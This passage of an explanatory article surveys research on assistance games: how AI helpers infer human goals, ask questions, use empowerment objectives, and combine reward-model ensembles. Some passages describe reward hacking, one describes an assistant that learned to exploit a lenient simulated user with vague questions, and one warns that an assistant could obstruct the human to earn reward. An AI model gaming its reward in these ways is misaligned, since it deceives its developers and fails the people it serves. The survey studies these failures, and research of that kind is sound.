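with the sum running over the human's possible actions a_H, and r standing for the estimated reward of the step. The important term is V(h′), whose counterpart in QMDP takes no account of what the human will reveal. In the search, the assistant's later choices can differ from one h′ to another, because the network makes a fresh prediction of the goal for each.

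Suppose the robot in Alice's kitchen simulates asking about the filling. In half of the simulations Alice answers "apple", the robot's belief moves to apple, and the best next action is to bake apple. The other answers lead to the other pies, and the average comes to 9. If the robot simulates waiting and Alice gives no hint, its belief doesn't change, so it can get at most 8.5, by asking one step later. The search therefore selects asking, without any rule about when to ask.

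A perfect network with unlimited search would do this. With 20 simulations, however, the search examines very little of the game and relies on the network's estimate of future reward for the rest. That estimate reflects the value of an answer only if the assistant has seen answers lead to higher reward often enough in training.

Discounting also gives a robot less reason to ask a question when the answer helps only much later. Laidlaw and colleagues set γ to 0.95 in a game that can last 1,500 steps, so a reward 32 steps away counts for less than a fifth of its full value. In the version of the kitchen example where Alice is about to board a plane, asking subtracts 1 now and adds 5 to the expected value of the pie. If the pie is 32 or more steps away, the 5 points are discounted to less than 1, and a robot with this discount would not ask.

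The belief is simplified too, because the network predicts a separate probability for each cell. If a house is equally likely to be all wood or all stone, each wall cell gets a 50% chance of being wood, which doesn't capture the fact that the cells must match. The search can still use that fact, because once the human places a wooden block, the network can predict wood everywhere. This works for houses, whose reward is roughly a sum over cells. It would work less well for goals whose value depends on combinations, such as a menu of dishes that have to go together.

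### Comparisons with reinforcement learning and imitation

The researchers also trained two assistants by imitation. The first learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated sessions with the blueprint removed, and acted mainly on high-confidence predictions, much as code autocomplete does. The second started from that network and learned to copy an experienced player who had helped people build. In the table, the human's actions are the blocks that a simulated human placed or broke.

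| Simulated human | Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Imitation only | PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation with planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation with planning | Predicting the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
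| Imitation with planning | Copying an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation with planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The best version of PPO received reward only for its own blocks, plus a training bonus for choosing the right block type. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks could be dangerous, because an assistant that gets no reward for the human's work may learn to get in the human's way and do the work itself.

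The comparison with imitation is less conclusive than it looks from the numbers. The imitator had only nine recorded sessions of the expert helper to learn from. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings, but an imitator with far more data might do much better. The researchers did not test training on human preferences, partly because it is hard to judge whether a single step to the left was more helpful than a step up.

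With the search switched off after training, AssistanceZero did just as well and built 27.3 percent of the house, so the network had already learned what the search contributed. A version without memory built nothing useful, which suggests that the help depends on the human's earlier actions as well as the current state of the house.

### The study with sixteen people

Sixteen participants each received a different house and built it five times. The first round was practice. In the other four, they built once alone, once with AssistanceZero, once with the imitator of the expert helper, and once with an experienced human player. The order of these four rounds varied between participants to balance out the effect of practice. Nobody told them which assistant they had, and none of the assistants had seen the houses before.

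People placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human player, with margins of error of 0.3 to 0.5. The assistant helped real people, but clearly less than a good player did. The task suited it in that participants had the blueprint in front of them and had already built the house once, whereas people who ask for help often haven't decided what they want.

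### Which behaviors appeared

Laidlaw and colleagues show three behaviors in videos. In the first, a person marks the outline of a foundation and the assistant digs inside it. In the second, a person starts a roof, and the assistant continues it while the person works elsewhere. In the third, the assistant has built the walls one block too high. The person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helps break the rest. Several participants also praised the assistant's response to corrections. The researchers did not count how often these behaviors occurred, so the videos show that the assistant can do these things but not how reliably.

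They describe the assistant as understanding pragmatic communication, which means reading an action as a hint. But it probably learned that outlines are good evidence of where a foundation goes, not that people draw them as hints. The simulated human in training planned as if its partner would do nothing, so its planning gave it no reason to hint. It could have picked up the habit only from the recordings of people who had a helper.

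| Behavior | What the building game shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant asking | The assistant has no action for asking a question | Untested |
| Postponed asking | It can start on shared work such as the foundation, but can't ask later | Untested |
| Keeping options open | Either player can remove a wrong block | Hardly tested |
| Caution | No single mistake subtracts more than about 1 | Hardly tested |
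| Learning from behavior | It infers the house from the human's building, and needs memory to do so | Kept |
| Deference | It extends a correction to similar blocks; nobody could tell it to stop | Kept for corrections, untested for stopping |

The most important missing behavior is asking questions, because the search's main advantage over QMDP is that it can estimate the value of an answer. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games give an assistant a reason to ask clarifying questions, but their assistant could only build and watch the human. The closest it could have come to asking was to place a block it was unsure about and see whether the human broke it, but they describe no case of this.

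### An assistant that asked by moving into view

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) gave an earlier example of learned asking, in a much smaller world. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, they trained two networks together to collect objects on a grid. One network, the principal, stood in for the human, and the other was the assistant. Only the principal knew which kind of object to collect. Both received a reward of 1 for each right object and lost 1 for each wrong one. They could not send messages, so they could communicate only through their movements.

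The assistant learned to infer the right objects from very little movement. In a version where every step by the principal was penalized, the assistant earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points, while a principal trained to work alone earned only 1.2. The principal barely moved, and in some games the assistant identified the right objects because the principal stayed still. In another version, each player could see only the neighboring cells, and the assistant followed the principal until a move revealed which objects were right.

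Asking appeared in a small L-shaped corridor with a single object. In half of the games the assistant already knew whether to collect the object, so the principal had little reason to use a step to tell it. When the assistant didn't know, it asked by moving into the principal's view. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step toward the object only if it was worth collecting.

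Nobody had programmed this exchange, and it raised the reward. If half of the objects are good, an uninformed assistant can expect 0 from collecting one, and a fully informed assistant can expect 0.5. The trained assistants averaged 0.5, while the principal's steps subtracted about 0.1. But the networks had practiced on all eight possible games. They had also learned the signal together, so a person who saw the assistant approach might not recognize this as a question.

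The study with people did not include asking. Ten participants each played 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 without, on a larger grid with lemons and plums. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 alone. Two networks that had trained together averaged 4.6. Woodward and colleagues traced the gap between 4.2 and 4.6 to the 12 percent of games in which the assistant inferred the wrong fruit. In the other games, people did as well with it as its training partner had. The assistant had learned to act on a belief about the fruit that it formed using the habits of the one network it trained with.

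### How much depends on the simulated human

AssistanceZero needs a simulated human to train with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two were trained with reinforcement learning to build houses as efficiently as possible. Three imitated recordings of five people building a total of 18 houses, half of them with a human helper. The last three used piKL, which starts from an imitator and adds a search for actions that earn more reward. The table shows the two efficient builders and the best version of each of the other kinds. The error measures how badly each model predicted the moves of people building alone.

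| Simulated human | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient builder (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Efficient builder (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The efficient builders were too fast and did not move like people. The imitators moved like people, but their small errors accumulated and they fell behind. Imitation with planning came close to people in both speed and movement, and the assistant in the human study had trained with it.

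The researchers then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. Most assistants still helped partners they hadn't trained with, so learning from behavior doesn't require an exact match between the training model and the partner. Assistants trained with piKL models did best, and those trained with the efficient builders did worst, probably because efficient builders never hesitate or make detours, so an assistant trained only with them gives too much weight to a real person's stray move. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had similarly found that a robot learned best when it modeled its teacher as only moderately rational. However, only one of the eight assistants worked with people, so nobody knows how much less help the participants would have received from an assistant trained with a worse model.

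Asking depends even more directly on the simulated human, because the simulation determines which questions get useful answers. Laidlaw and colleagues propose to extend their method to chat, with messages as actions and a language model playing the user. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a simulated user so cooperative that it treated a vague question, such as whether there was anything to add, as a cue to reveal the next part of its hidden goal. The assistant soon learned to repeat vague questions, which earned high scores in training but failed on tasks that required asking about a specific constraint. A stricter simulated user that did not reward such questions fixed this.

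The assistant had found a good policy for the user it was given, so better search would only have found it sooner. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) raises the same concern about role-playing language models in general, since their conversations may cover only a small part of how real people talk to an assistant.

### Cheaper solutions that assume more about the human

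Two methods from 2026 avoid the expensive search, and both do so by assuming that the human will play a particular part.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* starts from a failure of ordinary inference. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes from a column of two blocks, and each will add one more block. The wide shape needs both blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose that the robot gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2, and the human places a block at the side. Someone who wanted the wide shape would certainly do this, and someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time. Bayes' rule gives

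0.2 · 1 / (0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0.5) = 1/3

so the robot still expects the tall shape and puts its block on top. If the human had put a block on top instead, the robot would have been certain of the tall shape. A human who wants the wide shape therefore has no move that gets it. This happens whenever the wide shape starts below 1/3, and assuming a more rational human doesn't help.

The method changes how the robot interprets the move. The robot imagines a human who knows that it reasons in this way. If this human wanted the tall shape, they would put their block on top, which leaves no doubt, rather than at the side, which leaves some. A block at the side must then mean the wide shape, so the robot becomes certain after one move. The paper proves that this single round of reasoning about what the human expects the robot to infer is optimal if every goal has its own signal and signaling loses no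 reward. Under those conditions, the computation takes about as long as planning for a known goal.

The proof assumes a fully rational human who chooses moves for their effect on the robot and never overlooks the advantage of putting the block on top, even when that advantage is tiny. Suppose instead that the human ignores the effect on the robot and picks at random when both moves are equally good for building. With the same starting belief, the ordinary robot finishes the wrong shape whenever the human wants the wide one, which is 20 percent of the time. The new robot finishes the wrong shape 40 percent of the time, because half of the people who want the tall shape place a side block without intending it as a signal.

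The paper's answer is that this robot gives people more control even if its model of them is wrong, because every shape now has a move that leads to it. That is true for someone who has noticed the code. The only tests are calculations for the block example, so we don't know whether people would notice it. Alice's kitchen doesn't qualify in any case, because asking subtracts a point.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues drop the requirement that the two players understand each other from the start. In their repeated one-step games, the assistant needs no belief about the goal and no model of the human. For each human action, it keeps a separate record of which responses have worked well, and it weights recent rounds heavily enough to follow changes. If Alice wanted pie every Sunday, the robot would learn that blueberry scored well whenever she left the rolling pin out.

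The calculation is feasible because of diminishing returns. An assistant's policy is a list of responses, one for each human action, and the human picks the action whose response best suits the goal. Each response added to the list contributes less than it would have to a shorter list. Known algorithms for problems of this kind achieve at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible value, hence the 63 percent guarantee.

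The human has to do most of the work. They must run a learning algorithm that plans for both players, then play their own half of the plan and change it rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The proof doesn't cover habits that people settle into in some other way. The assistant also has to see the reward after every round, as if Alice scored each pie. Learning is slow, too. Halving the average shortfall from the guaranteed level takes roughly 16 times as many rounds, or 4 times as many if the players agree on a code beforehand. Each game lasts a single step, so neither player can postpone a decision or keep an option open. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions under one fixed preference, such as an afternoon baking one pie, as an open problem.

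## Working with a short list of candidate goals, or with none

AssistanceZero handled its huge goal space with a neural network. Replacing the goal space with a short list takes less computation, because the robot can apply Bayes' rule easily and plan over the list as carefully as needed. Every behavior of the exact solution is still available if the person's goal is on the list, but problems arise if it isn't.

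A list can come from random sampling, a designer, or a language model. A particle filter samples a limited number of goals ("particles") from the starting belief, gives each a weight, and updates the weights as the human acts. A designer can fix a list of features that people might care about, such as how close a robot arm passes to a laptop, so that the robot only has to learn how much each one matters. A language model can propose goals in plain words based on a conversation and estimate which is most likely.

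For a list of goals g₁, g₂ and so on with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the update after the human takes action a is

w_i′ = w_i · π(a | s, g_i) / Z

This is the same Bayes' rule as before, but Z now sums over only the goals on the list. A goal not on the list has a weight of 0, and no evidence can raise it. Dividing by Z also removes any sign that all the candidates predicted the human's action badly.

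### Alice wants rhubarb

Suppose Alice wants rhubarb pie, but the robot's list has only apple, blueberry and cherry, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The robot asks whether she wants apple. She truthfully says no, so blueberry rises to 0.6 and cherry to 0.4. It asks about blueberry, she truthfully says no again, and the robot is now certain she wants cherry. The entropy of its belief has fallen from 1.49 bits to 0, so it expects no benefit from another question and bakes a cherry pie, which is worth 0 to Alice.

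Allowing for mistaken answers doesn't solve this. If the robot expects 5 percent of answers to be wrong and asks about all three pies, three refusals have the same probability under every candidate, 0.05 · 0.95² or about 0.045. The weights therefore return to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The only sign of trouble is the small value of Z, and normalizing removes it from the weights. If the robot had reserved 2 percent for "some other pie", the refusals would raise that to 28 percent, and if it had reserved 10 percent, to 68 percent. It still wouldn't know what to bake, but it would have a reason to ask an open question.

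Even Z is not always noticeably low when the true goal is missing from the list. Rhubarb and cherries are both sour, so Alice gets out extra sugar. If the robot thinks she would do this with probability 0.8 for cherry and 0.1 for each of the other two goals, the probability of cherry rises from 0.2 to 0.67. Z is 0.24, not far below the 0.31 for the bag of blueberries, which was real evidence for blueberry.

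The robot also has no reason to keep the missing goal achievable. If throwing out the rhubarb earns a point for tidiness, the robot throws it out, because no pie on its list needs rhubarb. Better planning doesn't help, because the robot only considers futures in which Alice wants apple, blueberry or cherry.

More evidence does not necessarily help either, because it can make the robot sure of the least bad of several wrong candidates. If one wrong candidate explains each of Alice's actions 10 percent better than another, and the two start with equal weights, the robot will consider the first 117 times as likely as the second after 50 actions.

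De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, found signs of overconfidence in an assistant that helped plan simulated day trips. The assistant suggested changes as a tourist chose from 100 sights, and used a particle filter to infer the tourist's interests, tolerance for high prices and biases. Even if the tourist simply liked or disliked each of the 20 topics, there would be over a million possible sets of interests, too many for the particles to cover. Late in the episodes, the assistant's uncertainty was low but the error in its inferred reward was high.

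The assistant was still useful because the tourist could ignore bad advice. After 18 interactions, tourists with the advising assistant had significantly better trips than those with any of the alternatives, most of which took over the planning. A version that could also change the trip itself outperformed the alternatives after 8 interactions, but the tourist could no longer veto everything it did. The tourists were simulated and usually rejected bad advice, but De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that people with certain biases might follow it.

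### Measuring whether anything on the list fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, keep the information that the ordinary update throws away. Their robot scores a path x by a list of features Φ(x), with weights θ that say how much the person cares about each. It assumes that people choose low-cost paths, with some noise:

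P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β · θ·Φ(x))

The number β says how closely the person's behavior follows the cost. Most systems fix it in advance. Bobu and colleagues infer it together with θ:

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) · b(θ, β)

If some θ makes the person's path look efficient, the robot's belief moves to that θ and a high β. If none does, it moves to low β for every θ. When β is 0, all values of θ predict the same behavior, so the demonstration doesn't change what the robot believes about the person's preferences.

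Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's list had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the researchers told people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the right weights with high confidence. When they told people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a preference that no feature on the list described, the robot's belief was concentrated at the lowest values of β and spread almost evenly over the weights.

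The measure failed in two other tests, once in each direction. In the first, which used a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that the laptop was what mattered. This is the same problem as the sugar in Alice's kitchen. In the second, people had to keep the cup close to the table. They lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favored dropping to table height at once, so a feature on the list looked like a poor fit until the robot had combined all 12 demonstrations. A low β can therefore mean that a goal is missing or just that the person moves differently than the model predicts. Bobu and colleagues also warn that a richer list makes a missing goal harder to notice, because something on it will explain almost any single action.

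For corrections during a task, the robot needs a faster calculation. It compares the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* the smallest sufficient push, k the number of dimensions of the push, and λ the weight on effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, so u is close to u* and β̂ is high. Someone trying to straighten a tilted cup may also lower it a little, but with far more force than lowering it would take, so β̂ is low. The robot converts β̂ into a probability that its features explain the push, and learns less from the push when that probability is lower.

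In a study with another 12 people, learning selectively from their pushes made no significant difference when the robot's model included the feature they were correcting. When the model lacked that feature, the selective robot ended significantly closer to the behavior they wanted than one that learned from every push. It avoided learning something false about the other features, though without learning the missing one.

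Bobu and colleagues suggest two responses to a poor fit. A robot sharing a task with someone could stop and ask for clarification, while one working on its own near a person could discard the correction and carry on. In Alice's kitchen, asking is clearly better. If she pushes the robot's arm away from the cherries and the robot discards the push, it learns nothing false, but it keeps reaching for the cherries and so fails to defer to her.

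### Asking about what the demonstrations left unclear

A feature can be on the list and still be poorly understood. Someone focused on keeping a cup upright may carry it past a laptop at a different distance each time, and the robot can't tell whether they don't care about the laptop or were just paying attention to the cup. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use this variation to choose questions. Their method compares how much each feature varies across demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations that optimize it and in simulations that don't. It then names the features that people probably neglected ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and requests new demonstrations that attend to them. When learning from these, it gives more weight to the named features and relies on the earlier demonstrations for the rest.

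In simulation, with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current attempt, or after being told which feature the robot was uncertain about. Normalized reward rose by 0.021 with the explanation and fell by 0.018 and 0.016 in the other two conditions. Most of the difference came from the special weighting, which accounted for what the new demonstrations were about. Without it, the explained demonstrations also lowered the reward, by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied it in all three conditions, the remaining differences were not significant.

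We learn little from the study about whether the robot would pick the right question with real people, because the researchers made sure that the explanation always named the right feature. Variation is also an imperfect trigger for questions. The method does not calculate whether an answer would change the robot's path, so it would question an easygoing person as readily as a demanding one. To avoid pointless questions, it uses a language model to remove features that a typical person would not care about. This can also remove an unusual concern before the robot asks about it, as it would with Alice's rhubarb.

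### Lists that grow during a conversation

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single hidden goal of an assistance game with a set of goals that can grow or shrink. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant has satisfied. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for 12, and add "no dairy" when the assistant asks.

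Their system, GOOD, uses a language model for each step. After a round of conversation, the model proposes new sets of goals, including some that the person has only implied, and removes unlikely ones. In one version, it then compares the sets in pairs. A clear win adds two win points to the winner and two loss points to the loser, and a tie adds one point to both sides. A set's score is its win points divided by its total points, and the set counts as trusted if its score is high and the score's estimated variance is low. Another language model receives both the trusted and the doubtful sets and chooses whether to act or keep talking.

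If Alice says she would like something tart, this system can add rhubarb, which it could not do by only reweighting three pies. But its scores are not probabilities that Alice wants each pie. The variance depends on the number of comparisons, so it can shrink when the language model compares more pairs, even if Alice has said nothing new. The second model also decides whether to ask a question, and no part of the system calculates the value of an answer.

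A test on 30 multiple-choice questions measured choosing from a list separately from writing one. In the first version, the list had 20 candidates and always included the right answer in several wordings. Pairwise ranking found it every time, while prompting a model to pick or to assign probabilities succeeded 56 to 63 percent of the time. In the second version, a language model wrote ten candidates itself, with no guarantee that any was right. Accuracy with pairwise ranking fell to 33 percent, slightly below the 37 percent that a model achieved by answering directly without a list. Ranking can't recover an answer that isn't on the list, though in a real conversation the person could say that something was missing.

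Ma and colleagues also tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and coding. In each domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat assistants that used only the conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost. The evidence is modest because there were several configurations to pick from, language models played the users, and another language model graded most of the results. In a small check, human graders ranked the methods similarly.

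### Empowerment: helping without a list

Another approach does without goals and tries to increase what the person can do. Empowerment measures how much someone's actions can influence what happens. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define it for a state s as

E(s) = max over p(A) of I(A; S_T | s)

where A is a sequence of actions, S_T is the state T steps later, and p(A) is a way of choosing the actions. I is mutual information, the number of bits that the actions reveal about the outcome. If every action has a predictable effect, E(s) is just the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can reach.

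Suppose Alice comes home with enough time to fill and bake a pie but not to make the crust. If the robot has done nothing, there will be no pie whatever she does, so her empowerment is 0 bits. If the robot has made a plain crust and there are four fruits in the kitchen, she can make any of four pies or none, so her empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The robot therefore makes the crust. Rhubarb pie counts as much as apple pie in this calculation, although nobody mentioned rhubarb.

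A cinnamon crust gives her the same 2.3 bits, because a cinnamon cherry pie counts as a different outcome even if it is horrible. The robot's best action also depends on T. If T is long enough for Alice to make a crust herself but there is only enough flour for one, the robot should do nothing, because leaving the flour alone keeps eight pies possible. Baking any pie rules out the others, so an assistant that maximizes only empowerment has no reason to finish one.

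A robot that maximizes Alice's empowerment also has no reason to ask her what she wants, because her answer would not change what she can make. The objective itself gives asking no value, so estimating empowerment more accurately would not make the robot ask.

Du and colleagues compared this approach with goal inference in a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. A robot could move the blocks but didn't know which square the person wanted to reach.

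| Robot's method | Success, person in corner | Success, person in center | Average steps in center, if successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two candidate goals, right one included | 100% | 100% | 2.57 |
| Two candidate goals, right one missing | 92% | 55% | 3.3 |
| Every square a candidate | 90% | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the robot put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside it, which gave the robot no new information, so nothing changed. This also happened when every square was on the list, so a complete list doesn't prevent the failure if the robot acts on a vague belief. Empowerment never failed, but the person took almost twice as many steps as with goal inference from a short, correct list. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. The robot could use a measure of fit like β to decide when to switch,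 though neither they nor Bobu and colleagues tested this.

In the user study, twenty people steered a simulated spacecraft with a software copilot that couldn't see the landing site. The copilot learned from a reward for landing correctly, and in one condition it also received a small bonus for empowerment. True empowerment took too long to compute, so the bonus measured how widely the craft's final positions varied over ten random continuations. People landed successfully 33 percent of the time with the bonus and 17 percent without it. The copilot had learned to slow and steady the craft, which helps wherever the pilot wants to land. Because the copilot also received the ordinary landing reward, the study supports adding empowerment to a goal-based reward more than replacing that reward with it.

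### Does more control mean more of what people want?

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that high empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward. They use "effective empowerment", which measures the influence of the actions a person actually tends to take, and show that its square root is at most a constant times the person's average reward. The proof assumes a long horizon and a person who is noisily rational, can eventually reach every state, and is equally likely to care about any of them. Because the average is over all those possible preferences, the bound does not guarantee any level of reward under the preferences Alice actually has.

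In the cooking game Overcooked, Myers and colleagues' assistant scored 91 in a cramped kitchen with a simulated partner, compared with 69 for an assistant that moved at random, 39 for one that inferred the reward, and 5 for one that used the older variance measure. The main danger they identify is that some goals close off others. For example, a couple who have a child will have fewer choices of vacation, but an assistant should not try to stop them from having the child.

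Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply the idea to code completion. When the next piece of code is easy to predict, typing it gives the programmer little influence over the program, so the assistant should write it and stop where a real choice begins. The training method takes programs that someone has already written, picks a random point in each, and finds the longest continuation that satisfies

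−log π̂(continuation | text so far) < η

where π̂ is a language model's probability and η is a threshold. The assistant learns to produce that continuation and then stop. This needs no ratings from users and no guess about what the program is for.

In Alice's kitchen, such an assistant would make the crust and leave the filling to her. This is like postponing a question about the filling, except that the assistant never asks it. This behavior works better for a programmer who is already typing than for someone who has come home hoping for dinner.

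Eighteen people tried the trained assistant on programming puzzles, along with an untrained version of the same model limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion. The trained assistant was preferred by 78 percent of them. They accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent for the untrained version, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. It also interrupted them less often, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333. The threshold in this study allowed continuations with a probability as low as 1 in 16, so the assistant's suggestions went well beyond obvious completions.

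Predictability is also only a rough guide to which choices matter. The assistant might stop at a variable name that is hard to predict but makes no difference, then write in a common but wrong assumption that ruins the program, because that assumption was easy to predict.

The table compares a short list that lacks the true goal with pure empowerment.

| Behavior | Short list without the true goal | Empowerment |
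|---|---|---|
| Relevant asking | Distorted: asks only what separates the listed goals | Lost |
| Postponed asking | Distorted: waits only as long as the listed goals allow | Lost: may do the shared work, but leaves the choice to the person |
| Keeping options open | Distorted: protects only the listed goals | Distorted: counts outcomes, wanted or not |
| Caution | Lost for harms that no listed goal counts | Distorted: leaves the sourdough jar alone however unlikely it is to matter |
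| Learning from behavior | Distorted: takes hints about rhubarb for hints about cherry | Lost: holds no belief about the goal |
| Deference | Distorted: an objection can only shift weight between listed goals | Untested |

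## Scoring actions with several reward models

A robot with a short list of possible goals can give each one a weight and update the weights as Alice acts. Developers of language models rarely write such a list. Instead, they collect people's judgments about pairs of responses and train a reward model, a network that predicts how good people would judge a response to be. An ensemble is several reward models trained to make the same prediction. Each model is in effect a guess about what people want, and developers treat disagreement between the models as uncertainty.

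Researchers mainly use ensembles of reward models to prevent over-optimization, also called reward hacking. A reward model is most accurate on responses like those in its training data. A language model optimized strongly for high scores will produce responses that the reward model overrates, so the score keeps rising after the real quality starts to fall.

### Building an ensemble

Most reward models learn from comparisons. For a prompt x, the standard formula gives the probability that a person prefers response y₂ to response y₁ as

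P(y₂ preferred) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))

where r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts r to fit the recorded preferences.

The simplest way to get several models is to repeat the training with different random seeds. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five models this way on the same data. The seed changed only the order of the examples and the starting values of the final layer, which produces the score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. This takes far more computation, but the models differ more.

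An ensemble of reward models needs less memory and computation when its members share most of the network. According to the survey of earlier work in *UMM-RM* (2025), developers have put several small output layers on one shared network or given each member its own LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights), and the adapters worked better against reward hacking. Adapters still need extra memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues for estimating uncertainty from a single reward model. One way to do this is with a Bayesian last layer, which keeps a probability distribution over the final layer's weights and produces a mean and a variance for each score in one pass.

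The reward models' scores also need a common zero point. The preference formula uses only the differences between scores, so a model could add 100 to every score for a prompt and still predict the same preferences. The lowest of three scores means little if one of the models does this. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each preference pair toward zero.

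### Combining the scores

Suppose three reward models score a familiar kind of response at 5, 5 and 4, and an odd one at 9, 8 and 1. The three usual ways to combine the scores are to take the mean, take the minimum, or subtract a multiple of the spread from the mean. The last column subtracts half the variance from the mean.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
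| Familiar | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | 4 | 4.56 |
| Odd | 9, 8, 1 | 6 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Odd, with a shared mistake | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The odd response has the higher mean score, but the familiar one has the higher minimum. The familiar one also wins under the variance penalty, unless the penalty is less than about 0.11 times the variance. If all three models make the same mistake and score the odd response at 9, it wins under every rule.

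Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that these rules are versions of one formula:

r̃ = −β · log(average of exp(−r/β))

The formula describes an adversary who shifts the belief toward low scores, subject to a penalty that grows with the size of the shift and is multiplied by β. When β is very large, the penalty keeps the belief almost unchanged, so the result is close to the mean. As β approaches 0, the result approaches the minimum. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, and exactly that if the scores are normally distributed.

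The scores 9, 8 and 1 are far from a bell curve. With β at 1, the full formula gives the odd response 2.1, but the variance penalty gives it −0.33, which is lower than any of the three models scored it. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version as a default for small ensembles, because a few members provide little information about the shape of the distribution beyond its variance. Even the variance estimate is rough, with a typical error of about 71 percent for five members.

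### Why the exact solution is not pessimistic

The exact solution maximizes expected reward, so it does not penalize disagreement itself. Suppose the three models represent three equally likely goals. If the robot can learn nothing more, it should pick the odd response, which averages 6, over the familiar one, which averages 4.67. A pessimistic rule picks the familiar response and so loses 1.33 points of expected reward.

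If the robot asks which goal is right, it can give the odd response in the first two cases and the familiar one in the third, for an average of (9 + 8 + 4) / 3 = 7. That is 1 point more than its best average without asking, so the exact robot asks whenever asking subtracts less than 1 point. The pessimistic rule scores only the two responses and not the option of asking, so it picks the familiar response.

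The exact robot is cautious because some outcomes are bad enough to pull down the average and because it might learn more by waiting or asking. A penalty for disagreement between reward models is very different, as the sourdough jar shows. Suppose each of five reward models is drawn independently from a belief that gives a 5 percent chance that Alice values the starter. There is a 77 percent chance that none of the five treats the starter as valuable. In that case, all five score throwing it out at 1, and the robot throws it out whichever rule it uses to combine the scores. If at least one model scores throwing it out at −50, a robot that uses the minimum score leaves the jar alone.

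As an ensemble grows, its mean score becomes more accurate, but its minimum score tends to fall, which makes a robot that uses the minimum more cautious. If the chance that Alice values the starter is only 1 percent, the exact robot throws it out. An ensemble of 1,000 models would almost certainly include one that scores throwing it out as harmful, so a robot that uses the minimum would keep it.

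Hahami and colleagues derive the pessimistic formula from the imagined adversary. A Bayesian derivation gives the same formula with the signs reversed, so uncertainty raises the score, and the odd response would get 8.2 instead of 2.1. The Bayesian derivation assumes that the chance of a response counting as "optimal" grows exponentially with its reward. Plain expected reward, which doesn't need that assumption, gives 6.

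The best argument for pessimism is that an ensemble's scores are not a reliable belief, especially after a search for high scores. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) bound how much the winning response's score can overstate its quality. If v is the variance of the error in the ensemble's mean score, the average overstatement among K candidates is at most

√(2v · log K)

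apart from any error that is the same for every candidate. With v at 1, that is 2.6 points for the best of 32 responses and 4.3 for the best of 12,500. The bound assumes that large errors are about as rare as under a bell curve.

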